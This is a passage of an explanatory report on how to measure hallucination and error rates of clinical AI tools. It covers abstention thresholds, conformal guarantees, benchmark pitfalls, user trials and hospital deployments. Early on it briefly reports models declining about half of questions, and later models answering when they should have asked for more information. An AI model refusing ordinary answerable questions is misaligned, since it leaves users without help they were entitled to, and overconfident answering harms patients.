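The minimum share of queries the system must refer here is (0.074 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98, or 5.5%. A system that gave every wrong answer lower confidence than every correct one could reach a 2% error rate by referring 56 queries instead of 300. If a seller promises a low error rate with fewer referrals than the minimum for that rate, the promise is arithmetically impossible to keep.

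Declining to answer can prevent hallucinations, but some models decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more of the questions it couldn't answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each declined about half of the questions. Declining this often may be tolerable where a librarian takes over, but not for a patient using a chatbot at night with nobody to ask. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

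### Conformal guarantees

A hospital could choose a threshold from the curve, but random variation in the test cases might make that threshold too lenient. Conformal prediction corrects for this, and its guarantee holds regardless of how good the model is.

Imagine software that suggests diagnosis codes, for which the hospital wants a list that contains the right code at least 90% of the time.

1. Staff collect a *calibration set* of 99 past cases with known codes, none of them used to build the system.
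2. For each case, they record the confidence that the software gave to the right code.
3. They set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these figures, so that the right code reaches it in 90 of the 99 cases.
4. For a new case, the software lists every code that reaches the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its figure is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it falls among the lowest ten, and that the list misses the right code, is at most 10%. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new case in with the old ones would not change the probabilities.

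If the software acts alone when the list has one code and hands over the rest, the 90% doesn't carry over to the cases it handles alone. For example, if half of 1,000 cases have one code, all 100 misses could be among those 500, for an error rate of 20%.

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error. The user chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each case and a target for its average. When the loss is simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the threshold is acceptable if

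(failures in calibration set + 1) ÷ (calibration cases + 1) ≤ target

Adding 1 counts the next case as a failure, to be safe. A target of 1% therefore needs at least 99 calibration cases even if none of them fails, and a target of 1 in 1,000 needs 999. This is about a third of what the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average risk over many possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that misses the target. Other versions of the method guarantee the target with, say, 95% confidence, and need more data.

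Sellers can use "conformal" to describe different promises. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters doubtful claims out of a model's responses, counts a response as error-free if the filter removes everything. Under that rule, the 14 errors in the worked case are 1.4% of all queries rather than 2% of answers, and a system that declined every query would meet any target. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes methods that instead control the error rate among accepted answers, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

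Changes made after calibration can also void the guarantee. Some products delete doubtful claims and then have a language model smooth the remaining text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that this smoothing can introduce new fabrications. Calibration therefore has to cover the output that users see.

### Flagging doubtful sentences in medical summaries

When one sentence in a discharge summary looks doubtful, a system can hand over that sentence rather than decline to produce the whole summary, which would waste the rest. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that highlights sentences in an AI-written summary that the record may not support, and sentences in the record that the summary may have wrongly left out.

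For hallucinations, the loss is 1 if a summary contains any unsupported sentence that the software failed to flag. The target was to keep such failures to at most 15% of summaries. GPT-5 labeled the calibration summaries, and GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, scored each sentence five times for support. With 350 calibration summaries, the rule allows 51 failures, since (51 + 1) ÷ (350 + 1) is 14.8%. The software then uses the cutoff that flags the fewest sentences while keeping failures within that limit.

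Summaries of hospital stays averaged about 17 sentences, about one of which was hallucinated. The software flagged an average of 2.3 sentences per summary and caught 86% of the hallucinations, but 12.5% of summaries still contained an unflagged one. Across five kinds of document, that share ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, always within the target. These figures use GPT-5's labels as ground truth, but on 46 documents that clinicians marked, the software flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences they identified.

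Controlling omissions required clinicians to review much more text. For discharge summaries, the software highlighted 236 sentences of the record per document, about two-thirds of the total. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians detected 60% of omissions with the software's help, up from 50% without it, and the reviews took no longer.

This tool is useful because it gives a hospital explicit control over the trade-off between missed errors and reading time. But a 15% target permits an unmarked hallucination in about one summary in seven. Bedi and colleagues chose that target as a moderate example, not as a clinical standard, and a stricter one would produce more flags.

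### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a particular patient

Bedi and colleagues describe their guarantees as "marginal", meaning that they hold on average over documents like those in the calibration set. Suppose a hospital's target is to miss hallucinations in at most 15% of notes, and 90% of its consultations are in English while 10% go through an interpreter. If the software misses a hallucination in 10% of the English notes and 60% of the interpreted ones, the average is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. The hospital meets its target even though patients who need an interpreter face four times the promised risk. A separate calibration set for each important group would reveal this, if the hospital has enough cases.

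At a clinic where half the consultations use an interpreter, the same software would fail on 35% of notes. The theorem's guarantee does not apply there because the clinic's cases are not exchangeable with the hospital's. Kotte tested this kind of transfer by calibrating thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. In Moon's study, an external threshold was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another. At a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than telling the model that it could abstain.

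In Kotte's study, adjusting the threshold after each answer cut violations from 60% to 4% when cases changed gradually, but it did not fix the 14 failed transfers. This method also requires someone to check whether the system's answers were right, so a hospital that relies on it has to keep paying people to review cases where the system's confidence was high enough for it to answer alone.

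## Checking whether benchmark results carry over to the place of use

A confidence threshold set on one group of cases can miss its target on another. Accuracy scores can also fail to carry over, even when the cases are similar. A benchmark score describes one model in one configuration, answering one set of questions in one format. A hospital that installs the product will have different cases and often a different configuration, and its staff or patients will decide how to use the answers.

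Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) that better benchmarks can close only part of this gap. A sample of real conversations is enough to check whether patients' questions resemble the test questions, but finding out whether patients follow the advice requires a study of patients.

### Memorized questions and saturated tests

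Many benchmarks are on the web with their answers, and developers train models on web text. A model may therefore have learned some of the answers in advance, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model gets 80% of new questions right and 98% of those it saw in training. If it saw 30% of a benchmark's questions, it will score 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 80% = 85.4%, but a hospital should expect 80% on new questions.

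Test answers can also leak through a product's document search, which may find the very page the question was based on. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in an experiment with 200 radiology questions. The pattern of results held when the analysis was repeated on the 169 questions that shared no source with the library the models searched. But those 169 came from earlier published question sets, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Buyers can rarely inspect training data, but hospitals record new cases every day, and buyers can test a model on cases recorded after it was trained.

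Benchmarks can also saturate, which means that most models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Saturation can hide large differences between models, as it does in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 marking criteria, and a language model generated most of the conversations. OpenAI published results for several of its models on two subsets. On the Consensus subset, whose criteria at least two physicians validated, o1 scored 91.5% and o4-mini 91.8%. On the Hard subset, they scored 7.9% and 17.5%. GPT-5-thinking-mini narrowly beat the larger GPT-5-thinking on Consensus (96.5% to 95.7%) but lost on Hard (40.3% to 46.2%). A seller could quote a Consensus score above 90% for any of these four models. The Hard scores don't estimate everyday accuracy either, because that subset's cases were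 chosen for their difficulty.

### Exam format

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Its headline finding was that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The prompts required the model to pick one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. The percentage represents 33 of 64 responses, which came from only four cases with 16 variants each, so it is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

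Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six frontier models on the study's 60 basic case descriptions. They varied the case wording and the answer format separately and kept the medical facts the same.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable advice, 60 cases | Undertriage, 4 emergency cases |
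|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | not reported |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Asking for answers in free text instead of as a letter raised undertriage from 21% to 50% on the same patient-style messages. Every free-text answer that failed advised the patient to see someone the same day, which the AI graders scored as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "emergency department now". Of the free-text answers, 60% also told the patient to seek more urgent care if some further symptom or reading was present. A benchmark that stops after one message can't show whether the patient would have checked for it.

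Free text can also produce better scores. In the researchers' earlier experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the multiple-choice answer for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Because the effect differs by model and by case, subtracting a standard amount from an exam score won't correct it, and the test has to use the same format as the product.

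Exam questions also always include a right answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions, and five frontier models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. The models also answered inappropriately on an average of 30% of 861 HealthBench questions, where the safer response was to ask for more information, decline or refer the patient. Instructions that stressed safety reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

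### Different cases, and records that contain mistakes

Exam questions are a poor sample of clinical work. *MedArena* (2026) let clinicians submit their own questions and choose between two models' answers. Only a third of these questions resembled factual recall, and most involved tasks such as choosing a treatment, writing documents or communicating with patients. Raman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues in which models that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records.

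Real records also contain mistakes, which most benchmarks leave out. Researchers can test how a model handles them by planting a false detail. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar, Sorin, Collins and colleagues gave six models 300 invented cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one fabricated item, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" (quoted in HealthDay). The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the item as if it were real.

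The rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompts. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, did not significantly help.

These percentages apply only to cases that contain a fabrication. If 2% of a hospital's records contain one and the model elaborates on 44% of those, about 0.9% of its outputs will have this fault. The method is still useful because the tester knows what is false, so graders don't have to debate whether an inference was reasonable, as they do with ordinary clinical notes. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) used the same idea in orthodontics, where 45 of its 100 questions named something that doesn't exist. It also graded each fabrication by its consequences,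 since an invented treatment protocol could mislead a clinician in a way that an invented citation would not.

### A different configuration: the SaFE-Scale experiment

Wind and colleagues' radiology experiment, SaFE-Scale, tested 34 models that a hospital can run on its own computers. It kept the questions fixed and changed what the models received with them. Before the tests, a radiologist labeled every answer option for the harm it could do. A wrong answer was a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The study measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, and it classed a high-risk error with confidence of at least 80% as "dangerous overconfidence".

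| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and options only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence: a clinician's short explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting evidence: the same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary retrieval: text from one search of Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
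| Retrieval in several steps: a report compiled by repeated searching and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take in | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, but ordinary retrieval raised it by only 2.5. A seller's claim that a product "answers from trusted sources" therefore doesn't show that it finds the right passage. Multi-step retrieval was the most accurate of the realistic options, but models using it were dangerously overconfident as often as they were without documents. The rate fell for 14 models and rose for 18.

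A confidence threshold would not have caught many of the dangerous answers. When the models received only the question, their confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk wrong ones. Agreement between models was also a weak safeguard. Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, and all three chose the same wrong answer 5.9% of the time on average when given only the question.

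Just 15 of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of the high-risk errors that the 34 models made without documents, and 33 of the models made such an error on the same question. If a hospital sees many cases like these, its rate of harm could be far above the average, and a larger model might not help.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the deployment condition than on the model. They attribute 43% of the variation in accuracy to the condition and 9% to the model family. But much of the condition's share comes from two conditions that supplied evidence written by clinicians who knew the answer, which no product can provide. Across the other four conditions, average accuracy varied by less than 5 points, while model families differed by about 18 points when they received only the question. A hospital choosing among existing products should therefore still consider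 which model each one uses.

Accuracy and safety were also more closely linked in these results than the paper's title suggests. In all six conditions, 40% to 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so conditions with far fewer errors also had far fewer high-risk ones. Smaller improvements in accuracy are less reassuring, since multi-step retrieval was 2.1 points more accurate than ordinary retrieval but had slightly more high-risk errors.

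The absolute rates won't carry over to a radiology department. The questions were multiple-choice and text-only, the models had freely available weights, and a different search system might do better than the two that Wind and colleagues tried. The harm labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first one's labels, agreed on which options were high-risk only 59.8% of the time.

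### Different users: the Oxford trial

A randomized trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 provides the clearest evidence that users can change a result. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest study of its kind. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and asked them to name the likely condition and choose what to do next. Some participants used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

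On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did so in 47%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The models alone chose the right next step 56% of the time, while people using them did so 44% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

Raman and colleagues reanalyzed the trial's data to see where the accuracy went.

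| What the evaluator scored | Relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| The model's answer to a complete, doctor-written scenario | 95% |
| The model's answer to a single message written by a member of the public | 83% |
| The model's answers in a back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
| The person's own conclusion afterwards | 34% |

About half of the loss happened before the model answered. People left out important information, and small changes in wording led to very different replies. A benchmark that used real patients' messages could measure this part of the loss. The rest happened after the model replied. The chatbots often mixed good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell which was which. No test that scores only the model's output can detect that loss. The total loss of 31 points does not depend on the order in which the researchers made the two changes, but the split between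 messages written by the public (12 points) and conversation (19 points) does.

The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill themselves. The study used only ten scenarios (Reuters, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*, The Express Tribune, 2026). All three models are now old, and no one appears to have published a randomized repeat with newer ones.

The nearest evidence on newer models is a small July 2026 test in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent three models vague opening messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", from a patient whose later messages pointed to a blood clot. Across four cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With a short instruction to ask first, none did. In one case, a vomiting patient turned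 out to be a diabetic who had skipped insulin. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models immediately asked about chronic illness or medication. The researchers wrote the patients' messages, so the test can't show how real people would have responded. The results suggest that a supplier can fix part of the problem with a few sentences of instructions, and that the newer models still needed them.

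A tool that fails with the public may still help doctors, so a trial with one group can't establish whether the tool will help the other. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions on skin conditions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers were wrong. They became more accurate overall but also relied on false answers.

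### Later model updates

A supplier can change the model after the buyer has tested it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free ChatGPT users in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. One of the models Hua and colleagues tested was "chat-latest", a name that OpenAI assigns to different models over time, so nobody can be sure of repeating that part of their experiment.

Updates usually improve average performance, in which case older test results understate how well the product works. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular task. Respan, a software vendor, reports that in a follow-up to the planted-error study, GPT-5 elaborated on 65% of the fabricated details, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A hospital can ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and rerun its own test before accepting an update.

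### The case for realistic benchmarks

Developers can accept most of these criticisms of exam questions and still argue that newer benchmarks predict usefulness. HealthBench scores replies in open-ended conversations on many aspects of quality. The Decoder reported that its AI grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. A later benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, tests tools for clinicians and is closer to their real work. Physicians wrote its conversations, which cover consultations, documentation and research, and at least three physicians refined the marking criteria for each one. GPT-5.4 outscored human doctors on it, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

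The best evidence that benchmark gains can carry over to real use is that three different measures improved together. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored substantially higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on health benchmarks including HealthBench Professional. In a separate comparison covering 3,500 responses, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of older models and of other physicians, who had internet access but no AI. They also judged that it missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context it needed. In live use, the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Better test-taking alone would probably not have improved the other two measures.

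That is a good reason to take such benchmarks seriously, although OpenAI produced all three measures. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rate of factual problems, so the 71% drop could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

All three measures have a more basic limitation, which is that they judge the reply and not what the reader does with it. The 30-point drop in the Oxford trial occurred at that stage. Approval from professionals doesn't measure this either. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers preferred notes written with AI help, but the AI did not make them any better at deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) likewise argues that choosing between pairs of answers is a poor way to measure clinical safety. *ClinConsensus* (2026) points out that HealthBench's scoring can also hide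 a serious fault, because strengths on some criteria offset failures on others.

HealthBench Professional may understate everyday performance because OpenAI chose cases that were hard for its own models, and in about a third of them physicians were trying to make the model fail. A buyer can reasonably use its scores to pick two or three products to test, since a model that does better on realistic cases will probably do better locally. But the buyer can't use the scores to predict the local error rate.

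### A procedure for a local test

Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with inexpensive checks on conversations, then studying people only where the answer matters. The steps below adapt that idea to a hospital that wants to buy software for drafting discharge summaries.

1. *List the differences.* Write down who wrote the benchmark's cases, whether each contained all the necessary information, whether the model could ask questions, who made the final decision and what the evaluator scored. Mark every answer that doesn't hold locally.
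2. *Fix the configuration.* Record the model version, instructions, document library, search settings and interface. If the supplier offers only a "latest" version, record the date as well.
3. *Draw recent local cases at random.* Use records written after the model's release, and keep the messy ones. Take extra cases from any group that the benchmark left out, such as patients who need an interpreter, and report them separately.
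4. *Plant some errors.* Copy about 50 of the records and insert one false detail in each, such as a drug that doesn't exist. Run them with and without a warning in the instructions, and keep the results out of the main error rate.
5. *Change one thing at a time.* Run the supplier's test cases in the hospital's configuration, then run the local cases.
6. *Mark the outputs blind.* Clinicians should grade errors and omissions by harm without knowing which run an output came from, and a second clinician should mark a sample.
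7. *Test the users.* Assign staff at random to complete cases with or without the tool, include some drafts with known errors, and score the document they would sign. For a patient-facing product, recruit members of the public and score what they decide to do.
8. *Keep the cases private and reuse them.* Run them again after every update, adding new ones each time.

Suppose the share of summaries with a serious error comes out like this, with 200 summaries in each row:

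| Test | Summaries with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Supplier's cases, supplier's configuration | 4% |
| Supplier's cases, hospital's configuration | 6% |
| Local cases, hospital's configuration | 12% |
| Local cases, after staff have corrected the drafts | 7% |

The rise from 4% to 6% is only four summaries and could be chance. The 95% interval for the 12% failure rate is about 8% to 17%, so the local cases are probably harder. The hospital should read those 24 failures before doing anything else. If most of them come from one ward's scanned letters, the hospital could exclude that ward or ask the supplier to fix the scanning. Staff corrected 10 of the 24, so any plan that relies on staff review to catch nearly every failure would need to change.

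At ten minutes per summary, marking the 600 summaries from the hospital's own runs would take about 100 hours. A hospital that can't spare that much time could start with 50 local cases, which would take about eight hours and be enough to reveal a large problem. If the tool does well on those, the hospital can run the full test before anyone uses the tool on live patients.

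## Measuring errors in clinical use and comparing them with clinicians' errors

A test on selected cases can't show what happens on a busy ward, where clinicians decide when to open a tool, how carefully to read its output and what to copy into the record. Several research teams have now measured errors in these conditions, and some also counted the errors clinicians make when they do the same work without AI. A hospital needs both numbers, because the tool's errors alone don't show whether it improves on current practice.

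### Epic's record summaries in seven hospitals

Epic sells hospitals electronic health record software that can summarize a patient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied 706 of these summaries from 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results of their preprint.

To count errors, the researchers built an automated detector that splits a summary into atomic claims and flags the hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on only five more, where its labels matched physicians' on 286 of 295 claims (96.95%). In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

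Five summaries are too few to show how accurate the detector's estimate of an 11.79% error rate is. If the nine disagreements between the detector and physicians are typical of the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all were missed errors. The uncertainty is larger if the detector's mistakes cluster within summaries. With a correlation of 0.05 between mistakes in the same summary, the 295 claims provide only as much information as about 75 independent ones, and the detector could disagree with physicians on as many as one claim in ten. False alarms could then account for most of the 11.79%. Having physicians mark another 50 summaries would narrow this range considerably.

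The feature used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good summary might need only a small share of them. The figure is a reason to look for omissions, but someone would have to read the unused notes to see whether the feature missed anything important.

The researchers also compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries and found that only 37.9% were equivalent in meaning. Some differences may be harmless, since two accurate summaries can emphasize different things. But a physician who has checked one summary can't assume the next one for the same patient will be equally accurate.

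In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the feature easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of distrust. If the detector is even roughly right, the bigger worry is that nearly half the clinicians would rely on these summaries with little checking.

### The Stanford discharge-summary pilot

Stanford's MedAgentBrief, whose drafts contained omissions more often (25%) than hallucinations (2%), ran for ten weeks in 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. It wrote drafts overnight, 1,274 in total, and covered 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Physicians used its text in 57% of their final summaries.

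According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the missing items were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A better language model would not fix either problem, but a later draft or access to more of the record might.

The 25% includes only the omissions that physicians noticed, since they could not report any they missed. The study's statement that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" therefore applies only to the ones they noticed. To count the others, an independent reader would have to compare the drafts with the full records.

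The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1.33 is the usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout. But only ten physicians answered the survey, and two of them had higher scores than before. About two-thirds felt that the tool saved them time, but the measured saving was at most three minutes per summary and was not statistically significant.

Stanford kept using the tool for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 before moving to a similar tool from its medical-records supplier, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. The pilot's error rates don't apply to the replacement, and the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate suppliers' tools.

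### Why these rates can't be ranked

Stanford also runs ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ChatEHR's summaries contain an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. The paper defines a hallucination as a statement with no support in the record and an inaccuracy as one that contradicts it. The broader definition of hallucination covers both, for an average of 2.33 per summary.

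| Tool | Errors, omissions excluded | Who or what looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's summary feature | About 7 flagged claims per summary | An automated detector, validated on five summaries |
| ChatEHR | 2.33 unsupported claims per summary | Software adapted from VeriFact |
| MedAgentBrief | Inaccuracies in 20% of summaries, hallucinations in 2% | Physicians using the drafts |

MedAgentBrief's large lead in the table may partly reflect how errors were counted. A busy physician had to notice MedAgentBrief's errors, while software checked the other two tools' summaries claim by claim. The audit of three note-drafting products showed that changing the grader alone can double an error count. The summaries also differ in length and purpose. MedAgentBrief always followed the same template for patients on one unit, while ChatEHR's users could ask for any kind of summary.

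Error rates from two studies may not be comparable even when both studies use the same method. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, used the CREOLA framework but warns against comparing its results with CREOLA's 1.47% hallucination rate, because the language, type of document, input and AI system all differed. To rank two tools, a hospital has to run both on the same patients and have the same people check the outputs.

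### What physicians miss when they edit

All of these tools depend on a clinician to correct their output. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well physicians do this at NYU Langone Health in New York. The study used two summaries of each of 100 hospital admissions, one written by a physician and one generated by a tool built into Epic's software. Epic staff co-wrote the study.

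Ten residents (physicians in training) had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each account. They didn't know which accounts came from the AI. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions.

The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. After editing, the AI's accounts were 3 points more complete on a ten-point scale but contained more hallucinations, by about 1 point. Overall quality was similar. A seller could truthfully report that residents edited the AI's drafts less, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that the drafts contained fewer false statements.

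Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* links this result to automation bias, which can arise in at least two ways. Clinicians may trust the software because it is usually right, or they may overlook errors because the text is fluent and looks finished. The NYU residents didn't know which text came from a machine, so the study is evidence only for the second. Alternatively, the residents may have caught the same share of errors in both kinds of text, and the AI's drafts may have had more to begin with. Counting the errors before and after editing would distinguish these explanations.

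The time limit may have made the residents perform worse than physicians would in normal practice. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, note that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not be enough to detect subtle errors. A physician who has treated the patient all week should do better. But one of the Stanford physicians found the AI's summaries especially helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge. With such patients, physicians have the least knowledge of their own to check a draft against.

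"A clinician reviews every draft" is therefore a claim that needs its own measurement. The errors that reach the record are

errors in drafts × (1 − share caught) + errors added by the reviewer.

If 1,000 drafts contain 100 errors, and reviewers catch 80% of them and add none, 20 errors remain. If a new version makes only 50 errors in the same number of drafts, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 50% of them, 25 remain. The final records would then contain more errors even though the drafts contained fewer, so measuring the drafts' error rate alone would not reveal the problem.

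NYU Langone has since linked every fact in the AI's drafts to the note it came from, which makes checking faster. The links don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no link. The health system also planned a randomized trial that would give the tool to only some clinicians.

### Clinicians' own error rates

The strongest argument for using imperfect tools is that clinicians make errors too, so demanding perfect software can leave patients with a worse alternative. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared AI and physician errors in hospital discharge summaries. For 100 hospital stays of three to six days, they had GPT-4 Turbo write a narrative from the notes. Two hospital physicians checked each AI narrative and the original physician's narrative against the same notes, without knowing which was which.

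| Average errors per narrative | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The physicians made up or misremembered things about as often as the AI did, and the small difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. A hospital that rejected this tool for hallucinating would be holding it to a standard its own staff don't meet. But the AI left out twice as much as the physicians did and made 60% more errors in total.

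Reviewers rated the two sets about equally for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5), but rated the AI's narratives as potentially more harmful (0.84 compared with 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means emotional distress or inconvenience). Six errors in the AI's narratives and five in the physicians' could have caused permanent harm. Ten of those 11 were omissions.

These results compare unedited AI drafts with finished human work. A reviewer who added one missing item to each draft would close the gap in omissions, although omissions are hard to notice. The comparison may have been unfair to the physicians, because some of their "hallucinations" could be true facts missing from the notes. The cases were relatively easy, since the researchers excluded long stays and any with more text than the model could process. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.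 The study gives good support for having AI write first drafts, but not for sending them out unread.

CREOLA's comparison with human notes is weaker. Asgari and colleagues report that refining their prompts brought major errors below previously published rates for human note-taking. But those rates came from other studies with different consultations and checkers, so the comparison has the same problem as ranking the hospital tools above. The best configurations were also selected from many, and each was tested on only 25 notes.

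### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The argument is stronger where expert care is scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy OECD countries (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult.

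Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to generate comments on their notes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool prompted the clinical officer to check his heart, and she heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent him home.

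Three studies show how typical that case is. The first reviewed the safety of the original version, which clinicians had to open themselves. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024. The panel found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes and harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the AI's responses. Only 3.4% of responses contained hallucinations, so a hallucination rate would have been a poor guide to harm. The most common harmful recommendation was an inappropriate drug.

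Clinicians acted at least partly on 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but on only 22% of the beneficial ones. Part of this gap may reflect inertia rather than automation bias. The researchers rechecked the responses with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Leaving the notes unchanged looks like following the advice in these cases, but like ignoring it when the tool offers a helpful correction. The AI's response led to no changes in 62% of consultations. The tool still fully or partly removed a risk in 118 consultations, more than the 67 in which its harmful advice reached the final notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

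Penda had earlier audited 100 random cases itself and found no unsafe responses among the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two reviews must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. Even within the physicians' panel, one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

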